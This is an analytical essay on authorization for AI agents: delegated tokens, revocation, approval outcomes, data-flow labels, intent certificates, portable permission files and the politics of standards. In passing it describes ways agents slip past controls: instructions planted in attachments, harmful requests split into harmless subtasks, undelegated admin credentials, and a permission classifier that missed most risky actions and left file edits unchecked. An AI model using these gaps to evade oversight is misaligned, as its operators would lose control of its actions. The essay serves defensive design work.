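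The billing agent may also have permissions of its own, such as access to every invoice for a nightly report. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) asks whether a second agent should act with the first agent's authority, its own, or neither. As with one user and one agent, the safest answer is to allow only what both are permitted to do, so the billing agent can read customer 4821's invoices for Alice but no other customer's.

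The billing service can enforce this only if the token records the whole arrangement. In OAuth's format for exchanged tokens, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  },
  "aud": "https://billing.example.com",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "customer": "4821",
  "exp": 1791360000
}
```

The token identifies Alice as the user, the billing agent as the current agent, and the planner as the previous agent. It is valid at one service, for one kind of access, until a stated time. This service defined the `customer` field itself because OAuth has no standard field for it. Under OAuth's rules, services must base decisions on the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information only. A company that wants to refuse any request that came through an outside agent therefore needs an additional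 rule.

The planner can get the narrower token by exchanging its own at the authorization server, which then has a record of who holds each token but must be reachable at every step. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuit, which lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Tallam describes one proposal that uses Biscuit tokens for long delegation chains. Its developers report that a check takes 0.049 milliseconds and that the system rejected all 600 attacks they tried.

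Many deployments instead let the agent log in as the user. If the billing agent has Alice's password, it can issue refunds as well as read invoices. The log records the agent's actions as Alice's, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers. NIST points out that this is particularly harmful in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who carried out a transaction. Its August post describes the same problem with coding agents, which often run under the developer's account on the developer's own machine.

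An agent can also gain authority that nobody delegated to it, because some calls return a new credential, a running server or another agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The computer arrives with an administrator's credential, but a check on the purchase would find nothing wrong because the order, price and delivery are all correct.

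Their system holds back whatever a call returns until a broker has determined what the returned resource can do and checked that against the task's limits. In tests on sequences of events that the researchers had chosen in advance, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Their safety proofs assume that every new resource passes through the broker.

### Expiry by time or by number of uses

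Suppose Alice's employer revokes the planner's authority at noon, while the planner is making 10 calls a second. Its token is valid until 12:01, and the service checks only the token's signature and expiry time. The service will therefore accept up to 600 calls after the revocation (10 a second for 60 seconds).

The employer could have the service check the token with the authorization server on every call. Almost no calls with a revoked token would get through, but each call would take longer, and all work would stop if the authorization server failed. Alternatively, the authorization server could notify services when it revokes a token. With a half-second delay, 5 calls would get through, and an offline service would not receive the message.

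Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, favours limiting the number of times an agent can use a token. An agent with a 50-use token must request a new one after 50 calls, and the authorization server refuses the request if it has revoked the agent's authority. The agent can therefore make at most 50 calls after the revocation, however fast it works.

Parakhin reports that this reduces unauthorised calls 120-fold. The figure comes from a simulation with no real agents or services, and it follows from the settings. One agent makes 100 calls per tick (the simulation's time unit), and the authority revokes its token at the start. A token that lasts 60 ticks allows 100 × 60 = 6,000 more calls, while one that lasts 50 uses allows 50. With a 500-use token, the ratio would have been 12. It is also 12 for the planner, whose calls would fall from 600 to 50.

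For slow agents, a use limit can be worse than a time limit:

| Agent's speed | Calls after revocation, 60-second token | 50-use token | Token with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call a minute | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 calls a second | 600 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 calls a second | 6,000 | 50 | 50 |

The slow agent could keep using its 50-use token for 50 minutes. A token that expires after 60 seconds or 50 uses, whichever comes first, is at least as safe as a token with only one of those limits.

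Use limits also lost their advantage in Parakhin's banking scenario, where ten agents act on average once every two ticks. An average of 32.3 unauthorised calls got through with use limits and 29.9 with time limits. A third scenario produced a reported 184-fold reduction, but its time-limited token lasted 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so it could never expire. When agents in that scenario checked every 10 ticks whether their tokens were still valid, 10.8 calls got through, compared with 16.0 under use limits.

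The 120-fold figure shows that a fast agent can do a lot in a minute, which is a good reason for shorter-lived tokens as well as for use limits. It doesn't show that expiry by time is "architecturally wrong for autonomous agents", the claim Tallam cites it to support.

The services that accept a use-limited token must count the calls, because a compromised agent can't be trusted to count its own. If five services each count separately, a 50-use token allows 250 calls. If they share a counter, they have to contact it on every call, and they could check for revocation at the same time. Use limits therefore work best for tokens that only one service accepts.

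A strict limit on the number of calls doesn't limit the damage they can do. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the 50 most harmful operations, and a single call can delete a database. Even after its access is revoked, an agent can retain the records it has already read.

### Revoking a whole chain

If the employer revokes the planner's authority, the billing agent should lose the authority it received from the planner. Revoking authority along the chain is harder than setting up the chain, because when agents narrow their own tokens offline, the issuer doesn't know which other agents hold the narrowed tokens. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation calls revocation across such chains "largely unsolved", and Booth and colleagues included how to revoke agents' keys among the questions in NIST's concept paper.

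Delays can also add up. Suppose the billing agent belongs to another company, whose authorization server accepts the planner's token one second before it expires and issues a new one valid for 60 seconds. Authority that the employer revoked at noon could then last until almost 12:02. The simplest remedy is a rule that no token may expire later than the one it came from.

Use limits need a similar rule. Suppose a planner can read invoices 50 times. If it gives three agents 50 uses each and keeps its own 50, it creates no new permission, but the total number of uses rises to 200. All four would have to share the original 50. Zhu and Wang describe a related trick, in which an agent allowed one free worker enrols four under different names.

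Somebody also has to know when a revocation is complete. The draft protocol *APS* (2026) includes signed records showing that a revocation has reached the end of the chain. Such a record would help an investigator, but a service that never received the revocation could not sign one.

### Outcomes other than allow and deny

Some calls are acceptable only if a person approves them or the gateway changes them first. In *Assurance Governor*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Zagarella (2026) considers a yes-or-no decision adequate for uniform rules but too limited for other cases.

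The most developed proposal for other outcomes is the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, now part of an OWASP security project. On its ACS page, OWASP describes the aim as controls that work across different agent frameworks. The program that runs the agent pauses at set points, such as before a tool call or when the agent stores something in memory. It sends the details to a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, and waits for one of five decisions.

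Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. Fogel works for Pillar Security, a founding contributor that sells controls of this kind, and calls it the first open specification for governing agents while they run. A few days later Fogel's claim would have been harder to make, because Microsoft has a separate proposal with the same initials. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is in public preview and also has five outcomes, but they are not the same five:

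| What happens to the call | OWASP | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| It goes ahead | `allow` | `allow` |
| It goes ahead with a warning | no separate outcome | `warn` |
| The program blocks it | `deny` | `deny` |
| It goes ahead in a changed form | `modify` | `transform` |
| A person decides | `ask` | `escalate` |
| The decision waits | `defer` | no separate outcome |

Suppose Alice's agent tries to email an invoice to a customer. The policy could allow the email, remove the bank details first, or require Alice's approval. With `defer`, the Guardian might wait for more information, such as whether the address belongs to the customer.

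`defer` is the least finished of OWASP's outcomes. Version 0.1.0 lists information that would help, but doesn't explain what the agent should do next. One developer could have the agent wait for a set time and then apply a fallback decision, while another could have it send the missing information and receive a new decision. Both products would follow the text, but they could not resolve a deferred call together.

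Changing a call is also risky. If one policy shortens a file path and another forbids certain folders, the shortened path may lead to a forbidden folder, so a gateway should check the call again after changing it. Even a single company's vocabulary is still changing. Microsoft originally treated redaction as an effect attached to a decision, but its agent toolkit made redaction a separate decision.

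These outcomes could work with AuthZEN, whose decisions can only be true or false. A decision point could return false and add "Alice must approve this" as context. A gateway that supported this context would request her approval, and any other gateway would block the call, which would be inconvenient but safe. Microsoft similarly requires a program to block the call if it has nowhere to send an `escalate` decision.

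### Approval fatigue

NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them. It compares this to attacks in which a criminal keeps sending sign-in prompts to someone's phone until they accept one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no measurements of how people respond to prompts from agents.

Tallam reports that the delegation protocol AITH referred 6.1% of actions to a person, allowed 79.5% and blocked the rest. If the planner made 10 calls a second and AITH referred the same share, Alice would receive about 37 requests a minute, more than anyone can consider properly.

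Attackers can also exhaust reviewers on purpose by producing many plausible requests, so *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) recommends limiting how many requests an agent can create.

A standard could let one approval cover several related actions. Alice could approve a plan at the start that covers every invoice search for customer 4821 but still requires a separate decision on the refund. NIST mentions work on such "flight plans". For high-risk actions, the approval should apply only to the exact call that Alice saw. In Zhu and Wang's system, approval to delete record `rec-123` doesn't authorize deleting `rec-124`, because the gateway stores a fingerprint of the approved call and checks each call against it before running anything.

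Replacing the person with an AI classifier would remove the fatigue but may introduce other errors. According to Tallam, Claude Code's permission system missed 81% of the actions it should have caught in a test that used deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The agent also made 36.8% of its changes by editing files, which the classifier did not check. The 81% figure isn't an error rate for ordinary work, because the scenarios were meant to be difficult. The unchecked file edits are more worrying, because a better classifier would not fix that problem.

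### When permitted calls leak data together

Most of the gateways compared earlier could not stop an agent from copying private code into a chat, because they check each call separately. A rule that permits reading the code and posting in the chat, but forbids doing one after the other, has to depend on what the agent did earlier.

Combining data can also reveal something that neither source contains. Suppose an agent is allowed to read an anonymous staff survey that gives each person's age and postcode, and a staff directory with the same details. It can match the two to find out who wrote each answer. This can be a problem even if nothing leaves the company, because Alice may be allowed to read both files but not to know who wrote each answer. Tallam separates this problem from attacks by planted instructions, since it can happen when every agent behaves as intended.

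Attackers can split a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless alone but together violate security policy. Tallam summarises an experiment in which this attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The experiment demonstrates the weakness but provides little evidence of how often it occurs in real companies.

Information-flow control, which GitHub's gateway uses, deals with the first kind of leak. An agent takes on the secrecy labels of everything it reads, and may write only to destinations that accept all of them. It keeps only the trust labels shared by everything it reads, so an agent that has read one untrusted web page can't produce trusted output.

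Labels on a whole agent also block harmless messages, such as the earlier "the build has finished". OWASP's standard has an optional feature called provenance, which records where individual fields came from. A chat message containing only a build number could then have fewer labels than the agent that sent it. But once a language model has read a secret, it is hard to prove that its next sentence doesn't depend on that secret. Field labels are therefore reliable only if the surrounding program copies the value directly or keeps the secret away from the model.

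PCAS, a related system, records which results and messages led to each tool call, and a separate program checks that record against the policy before the call runs. Tallam reports that policy compliance rose from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations where the program enforced the rules. These two results presumably measure different things, since compliance would otherwise have reached 100%.

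Labels don't solve the survey problem because both files may have the same label. An administrator would have to think of that particular pair in advance and write a rule for it.

Developers disagree about where to keep the history. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, argues that established policy engines such as OPA and Cedar can't enforce rules about earlier actions because they keep no record between calls. Microsoft's specification supports both Cedar and OPA's language, and avoids this problem by having the program that runs the agent keep the labels and send them with each request. AARM, another proposed specification, also requires a record of earlier actions and of the kinds of data an agent has accessed, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. A permission standard could therefore specify which facts about the past accompany a request and let each vendor choose the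 engine.

### Authorization based on what the user asked for

An agent often has more permissions than its current task needs. Zhu and Wang's intent system narrows them for each request. If Alice asks for a summary of this month's records, the system works roughly as follows:

1. The gateway reads Alice's own message, but not attachments, web pages or earlier answers from the model.
2. It produces a short-lived certificate that permits reading and summarising this month's records.
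3. It removes all other tools, such as bulk export, from the list that the model receives.
4. It checks each call and its arguments against both the certificate and the company's permanent rules.

If an attached document contains the instruction "export all records", the model may obey it, but the gateway blocks the call. Because the certificate can only remove permissions, a mistake in interpreting Alice's message can give the agent more than Alice wanted, but never more than the permanent rules allow.

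A task with several steps needs several certificates. If Alice asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one she picks, the certificate for the search doesn't permit deletion. The gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion after she picks a record.

Zhu and Wang first tested the system on 176 artificial tasks. With reference certificates, where the interpretation of the request is already settled, a combined measure of exposed tools and unsafe routes fell from 1 to 0. This is evidence that the enforcement works, but not that the system can do the harder step of working out what somebody meant.

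They then ran 306 trials with language models in the loop. No unsafe action ran to completion, but the gateway accepted unsafe proposals at rates between 9% and 27%. All of these were drafts that nobody executed. A stricter way of producing certificates eliminated these acceptances, but the agent then completed far fewer useful tasks. They conclude that the precision of the certificates is now the main obstacle.

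Tallam describes a similar system, PAuth, which derives the expected tool calls from the task's description and records where each argument should come from. In tests, it completed every harmless task and raised a warning for every attack. Both sets of results come from the systems' own developers. Real requests are often vaguer than test tasks. For example, "sort out this customer's account" could reasonably be read with or without permission to issue a refund.

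### Should agents see what they may do?

Listing only the permitted tools keeps an agent from making plans that rely on forbidden ones, and it also keeps the model from seeing any malicious descriptions attached to those forbidden tools.

Hiding tools has some drawbacks. An agent that can't see the refund tool may tell Alice that refunds are impossible, when she only needs to request access. The list of visible tools also can't express permissions that depend on arguments. If the agent may push to feature branches but not to `main`, the push tool has to appear, and the agent can learn the limit only from an explanation or a failed call. A list of permissions also helps an attacker who has taken over the agent, though the attacker could find out most of it by trial and error.

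Under MCP's July 2026 revision, a server's tool list may no longer vary from one connection to another, according to the Model Context Protocol project's changelog. The list can still depend on the caller's scopes, so Alice and an administrator can see different tools. But a server can't show Alice's agent the refund tool on one connection and hide it on another if both use the same token. To give each task a separate list, a gateway can obtain a narrower token for that task or filter the list before passing it on.

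The server must also label each list with how long a client may store it and whether the stored copy is public or private. A server that tailors its lists to each user should mark them private. If it marks Alice's list public, a shared cache could send it to other users. They might then see the names of tools they can't use, or not see tools they can use, but the server would still check their calls.

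A stored tool list can also be out of date after a permission is revoked. If a server lets clients keep its list for ten minutes, the refund tool may remain visible for up to ten minutes after Alice loses permission to use it. This does no harm as long as the server refuses the call.

### Required core or optional extension?

A standard with a large required core keeps out small developers, as the POSIX group's broad task suggests, while one with too many options produces systems that don't work together, as OAuth 2.0 did. OWASP's standard combines a required core with optional profiles to avoid both problems. The core includes all five outcomes and a tamper-evident session history, but not provenance or digital signatures. Its format has a place for statements of the user's intent, but products don't have to use them.

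The core should probably contain whatever makes a product unsafe when it is missing, as long as every developer can afford to build it. An extension can contain the rest:

| Feature | Required core | Optional extension |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | name the user and the current agent, and never widen a permission | tokens that agents can narrow offline |
| Revocation | an expiry time, and no token that outlasts its parent | use limits and revocation notices |
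| Outcomes | "allow" and "deny", with any unknown outcome treated as "deny" | approval, changes to calls and deferral |
| Data flow | block the call if a rule needs a label that is missing | labels and the rules for combining them |
| Intent | permanent limits that no request can widen | a certificate for each request |
| Tool listing | check every call, whatever the list contains | lists tailored to the caller |

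Delegation has the strongest case for inclusion in the core standard. If one service in a chain drops the user's name, no later service can recover it, so an optional field would fail in the long chains that need it.

Whether a standard should cover approval is a closer call. Many agents already ask their users for confirmation, and a common format would let one company's policy require approval in another company's product. But companies would also need to agree on who can approve, how long to wait and exactly what that person sees. The gap in `defer` suggests that OWASP put at least one outcome into its core too early.

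A standard would do better to treat unlabelled data as secret and untrusted wherever a policy depends on labels than to require every server to supply them. Labels would be most useful if they were mandatory, because a single server that omits them leaves a gap in coverage. But most servers have no labels today, and a requirement might lead their developers to mark everything as public. Treating unlabelled data as secret and untrusted would give developers a reason to add accurate labels, though many calls would be blocked until they did.

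Intent certificates are the least ready for a core, since even their designers haven't found a way to make them precise without making the agent much less useful. A core could still allow for them by letting extensions remove permissions but never add any. A product that didn't support certificates would then allow more than Alice asked for, but never more than her employer's permanent rules permit.

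Even that would be too much for some companies, so the two sides have to work out which extensions they share before the agent starts work. Under OWASP's standard, they exchange lists of profiles at the start of a session, and a Guardian may refuse an agent that lacks a profile the Guardian's policy requires. MCP now has a field for extensions as well. But a careless or dishonest program could declare support for data labels and then send none, so the gateway has to check for the labels on every call.

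## Is it better to standardise now or to wait?

Companies that use several agent products already have to deal with the differences between their permission systems. An early standard would reduce that work, but it could also lock in a poor design for decades. The case for standardising now is stronger for permission requests, which already have a common format, than for turning a user's sentence into permissions, which nobody can yet do reliably.

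### What incompatible systems cost

Suppose a company uses four agent products and changes 50 permission rules a year. If each product has its own permission file, the company has to make 200 edits. If one edit in 50 contains a mistake, the files gain four mistakes a year, each affecting one product. With one common file, the company would make 50 edits and one mistake, which would affect all four products. The common file saves three-quarters of the edits, and one correction fixes the mistake everywhere, but the number of wrong permissions in this example is the same.

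Translating between formats has its own drawbacks. Five formats need 20 one-way translators if each is translated directly into the other four. With a common format, each needs one translator into it and one out of it, or 10 in total. Adding a sixth format takes 10 more direct translators, but only 2 more with the common format. Neither approach resolves differences in meaning, such as conflicting rules about which permission takes precedence. Using the common format also means translating each rule twice, and each translation can lose detail.

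*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured such errors, although in translation into a single formal policy system rather than between products. A language model translated a policy ten times. Only three translations matched the perfect score of a version written by hand, and the worst scored 0.533 out of 1. In 75 trials across five of the translations, 8 failed, 7 of them on the same task. The original policy allowed cancellation on any of several grounds, but the translation made one of them compulsory. People notice a mistake like this because the system refuses something it should allow, but a mistake that allows too much may go unnoticed for months.

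Limits can also disappear inside one company's system. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an approved policy restricts an agent's emails to certain recipients and content, but the system issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly but has no way to enforce the missing limits.

Audits are hard to compare for similar reasons. A count of blocked calls means little if one product blocks calls that no rule mentions and another allows them. Research prototypes are also hard to compare. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of Progent and Conseca, which both control agents through policies. Progent lets users' prompts change the policy, while Conseca divides the work between two agents, and there is no common formal basis for comparing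 them.

Industry figures measure demand more than the cost of incompatibility. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) predicts that companies will have to write their own code to carry policies across every integration, and says that connecting the various standards is "nobody's job yet". Forrester polled 47 technology vendors in late February, and 40% said customers were explicitly asking for a control plane, a product that governs agents from several suppliers. These are sellers' reports about a type of product, and they don't estimate the money or hours lost to incompatibility.

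### Portable permission files for coding agents

Developers of coding agents have started to build common formats without waiting for a standards committee. Many programmers use several agents on the same project, and each agent has its own permission file. *quickie single source of truth agent permissions*, a short script by one programmer, generates these files for Claude, Codex, Gemini and opencode from one list of commands to allow, deny or ask about.

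*agent-perms*, an open-source project, has a fuller format, with software that converts rules to and from each agent's own file. Three of its rules could look like this:

```json
[
  { "tool": "Bash", "pattern": "git:*",      "tier": "allow" },
  { "tool": "Bash", "pattern": "git push:*", "tier": "ask" },
  { "tool": "Bash", "pattern": "sudo:*",     "tier": "deny" }
]
```

Denials outrank "ask" rules, which outrank permissions. The agent can therefore run most `git` commands freely, needs approval to push, and can't use `sudo`, which runs commands with an administrator's powers. The project rates its own conversions:

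| Agent | Rating | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | lossless | nothing listed |
| OpenCode | near-lossless | tools specific to the agent |
| Codex | near-lossless | some approval settings |
| Crush | lossy | denials, patterns and modes |

Crush has only a list of permitted tools, so all three rules above are lost. Crush's defaults then determine what happens when the agent tries `sudo`. Even the term "lossless" refers only to the file, not to the permission decisions that result from it.

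A second project, *agentseam*, is more cautious. According to its documentation, no two coding agents have the same kind of permission model. For example, a user might have a rule that denies `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet. VS Code's setting can withhold automatic approval, but a person can still approve the command, so *agentseam* reports an error when the user tries to convert the rule for VS Code.

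The two projects also describe Codex differently. One converts named profiles and sandbox settings, while the other describes a program that checks how each command begins. If Codex uses both, the "near-lossless" label applies to only part of its permissions.

Even a perfect conversion would depend on the agent to enforce the result. The agentseam project grades how 27 coding agents treat an outside program that checks calls before they run. It found none that blocks a call by default if the checking program crashes. Cursor can be set to do so, 16 others let the call through, and agentseam cannot control calls in the remaining 10. Most of these grades come from documentation, since the project has tested only four agents live.

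The number of common formats is growing too. *agent-contracts* has a rival, a YAML file that also limits what an agent may spend. If two common formats each supported the same five products, developers would need 22 translators, including two to convert between the formats, whereas translating directly between the products would take 20.

One format may spread because other projects copy it. The agent-perms file accepts Claude Code's permission rules unchanged, so moving from Claude Code takes one command. This gives Anthropic's syntax an advantage without a decision by any committee.

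### Is it too early to agree?

In June, George Fletcher asked the OAuth group whether it was "way too early" to combine its seven drafts on delegation, according to the IETF minutes. Dick Hardt suggested that anyone with a new proposal should first define the problem and explain why nothing else can solve it. That test would save the group some work, but it could also exclude a good idea whose use isn't obvious yet.

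Some of the problems are still research questions. Surapani and colleagues consider turning a task described in ordinary language into enforceable limits one of the hardest problems in the field. If the model that will carry out the task also writes its own limits, an attacker who manipulates the prompt can widen them. The system could instead ask the user to approve a proposed set of permissions, use pre-approved templates, or apply a mathematical account of how sentences map to permissions. None of these approaches yet comes with formal guarantees.

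Agents may also need different safeguards from those used for people. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often require a second person to approve a sensitive change. This works because two people tend to make different mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may share a blind spot or fall for the same malicious text, so a second agent's approval adds less protection. Permission frameworks ranked third in importance among AI security priorities in interviews and a workshop with security experts. The report calls the development of these frameworks "relatively nascent" and recommends prototypes, a catalogue of failures and open standards.

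Supporters of early agreement reply that a standard can leave unsettled matters for later. SynapBus proposes making time limits, rate limits and approvals optional extensions. It accepts that leaving permissions out of MCP at first was probably right, because a fixed model would have slowed adoption, but argues that the gap has since grown too wide. Optional extensions answer the objection about changing needs only if the core is correct, because they can't easily repair a core that identifies the wrong party or drops the user's name.

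Trials are the usual way to find such mistakes. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how international standards bodies designed a set of network protocols called OSI in the 1980s and tried to complete the specifications before working products existed. Governments, IBM and other large companies supported OSI, but its complexity made compatible products hard to build. The rival protocols, TCP/IP, developed through repeated testing. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work through email that ran on TCP/IP, which now carries the internet's traffic.

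Even a protocol that works well can need a redesign before it becomes a standard. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) cites QUIC, a protocol for sending data that Google introduced. QUIC needed years of standardisation and significant changes before it became part of the internet's basic infrastructure. The paper also warns that if companies' own agent protocols dominate too soon, their design limits could become permanent.

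Those who want to standardise early argue that later corrections may reach users very slowly. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. DNSSEC, which protects the system that translates website names into network addresses, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. Bucknall and colleagues blame the slow uptake on costs, difficult installation and weak incentives, since a website gained little from protecting its own visitors while the old version kept working.

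These histories are better evidence for early security than for early standards. A complete HTTPS standard existed in 2000, and the long delay in adoption came afterwards. Permission rules should be easier to add later than encryption, at least within one company. Encryption needs support at both ends of a connection, but a company can put a gateway in front of its own servers without anyone else's cooperation. It loses that advantage when its agents use another company's servers. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that MCP already has a security deficit.

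MCP's history supports arguments both for standardising now and for waiting. After only eight months of use, its maintainers decided they preferred another method to automatic client registration. But existing software depends on the old method, so that method will keep working for at least 20 months after the decision.

### Who would control the standard?

An early agreement would probably give the most influence to the companies already in charge of MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts it, has at most eight platinum members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one representative to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members share one board seat, and the silver and associate members have none. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter. Within MCP, two lead maintainers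 have final authority for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed.

Bucknall and colleagues, who compiled these details, worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products or refuse a security feature that doesn't suit them, though they don't accuse anyone of abusing this power. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly selected participants appoints the leaders, and 20 participants can petition to start the removal of a leader. Even so, companies pay many people to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019.

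Waiting doesn't remove the influence of large companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that corporate platforms will set the standards if official bodies are too slow, and that nobody can retrofit a common system once the platforms' practices are entrenched. The second claim is too strong, since QUIC changed substantially after Google released it. But the spread of Claude Code's syntax shows how a company's design can become a reference point without a vote. Concentrated control can even help with security, as Bucknall and colleagues admit, because a few people can impose a fix quickly if they want one.

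### When everyone shares a flaw

When a client starts an MCP server on the user's own machine, it runs a command from its configuration. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official libraries pass this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the configuration can therefore run any program. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* puts the flaw's scale at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 server instances, though neither figure is a count of the systems an attacker could reach.

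Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", because MCP relies on the configuration being trustworthy, and left safeguards to the developers of host applications. One proposed fix would have allowed clients to start only verified servers, so every existing server of this kind would have needed an update before it could start again.

Supporters of a standard can reply that five separate designs might contain five different flaws, with fewer people looking for each. They can also point out that products can follow the same standard without sharing code, but separate code didn't help here. The Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust libraries all had the flaw because they followed the same design. A mistake in a standard conflict rule would likewise spread to every product that passed the tests. This is a good reason to test a small core in several products before making it compulsory.

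### Positions and interests

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | NIST | helps industry develop voluntary standards | government body, with a stated aim of US leadership |
| 21 March | SynapBus | agree on a small core now | makes agent software with its own access control |
| 21 March | Dumbris | scopes and gateways will probably spread together, and convergence matters more than which model wins | publishes on the site of MCPProxy, a gateway |
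| Spring | Forrester | adopt today's partial standards and prepare for better ones | sells research on control planes |
| 1 June | Fletcher | define the problem before choosing a solution | co-wrote some existing OAuth work |
| 1 June | Kasselman | fix current systems now and replace infrastructure over a longer period | co-wrote the AIMS draft |
| 1 June | Hardt | extend OAuth where that is enough, and otherwise start afresh | designed AAuth |
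| July | Gekker and colleagues | build prototypes and open standards together | some work for companies that sell agent monitoring or security testing |
| October | Bucknall and colleagues | build in security early and make leaders more accountable | two work for a university and a research foundation |

The people cited here disagree mainly about how much of the present system to keep. None of them wants to standardise everything at once or to stop work on standards.

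### Ways to combine use and agreement

A mixture of the two routes can test a design in the market while a committee settles its details, much like the hybrid in the economic model. Six practical versions differ in who can begin and what is likely to go wrong:

| Approach | Who could start it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A small core with extensions | MCP's maintainers | essential features end up in incompatible extensions |
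| A profile of existing standards | the IETF or the OpenID Foundation | the profile inherits their gaps, such as the lack of common scope names |
| A reference gateway | the Agentic AI Foundation | other products copy its mistakes |
| Public conformance tests | a university, NIST or a group of customers | products pass the tests but differ in cases the tests leave out |
| Purchasing requirements | a large company or a government agency | each buyer asks for something different |
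| A legal mandate | a legislature or regulator | the law fixes an unproven design, or companies comply only on paper |

Public tests seem the best place to begin. A customer can publish a few rules and the decisions it expects without asking any vendor to change its format. The results would show where products already agree, and those parts could form the core of a standard. They would also reveal disagreements that a committee might otherwise discover only after publishing the standard.

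Somebody would have to maintain the tests as products change. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that compatibility depends on message formats and on lasting procedures for managing versions, checking conformance and making changes. A foundation can provide these procedures more reliably than a project that one developer may abandon.

SynapBus proposes an open-source reference gateway that would enforce the standard rules for servers with no permission system of their own. This would help small developers immediately. The Agentic AI Foundation already hosts two gateways, so it would have to choose one or require both to pass the same tests. The second option is better, because a test that only one product has to pass may just describe that product's quirks.

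A profile such as AuthZEN's for MCP would be the quickest to write, since its designers can reuse specifications that companies already support. But an agreed request format only helps with products that send requests in that format. For websites, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests starting with steps that one party can adopt alone and leaving formal standardisation until later. A permission profile could also be adopted one company at a time if it gave each company better logs or simpler policy changes before its partners joined.

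### Pressure from buyers, laws and incidents

The spread of HTTPS offers some evidence about the effects of purchasing and legal pressure. Payment card companies required encryption for financial transactions, so online payments used it long before most of the web did. Wider adoption followed when Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and easier to get, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016. These changes came close together, so it is hard to say how much the mandate contributed.

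Mandates for OSI were less successful and faded in the United States and Europe as TCP/IP spread. The difference suggests that a mandate works better when suppliers already have working products that meet it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures for agents, including free certification tools, warnings about unverified servers, and requirements from large buyers. They caution that these can help only after the protocol defines the security features, many of which are still missing.

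NIST's initiative doesn't impose such a requirement. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary from March, expects NIST to coordinate industry through voluntary guidelines, though it also claims that the initiative turns the risks of agents into a compliance obligation. It quotes NIST's warning that without interoperability and confidence in agents, developers may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". Biometric Update reports that NIST will pass the lessons of its agent identity project to the standards bodies, so NIST may influence industry through their documents before any law is passed.

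In March, Dumbris asked whether agreement would come before a major breach forced it. The internet's first serious attack suggests that a breach might not be enough. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then online. It exposed the danger of relying on trust between users, yet most of the web remained unencrypted for decades afterwards.

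Recent agent incidents have had limited effects on MCP itself. After the April disclosure, the maintainers clarified the protocol's security policy but did not adopt the proposed restriction on starting servers. Downloads of the main libraries continued to rise, though that doesn't show whether companies tightened their own permissions. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a company can narrow its agent's access the same day without anyone else's agreement. There is more pressure to change a standard when no company can fix the cause alone, but those fixes also break the most existing software.
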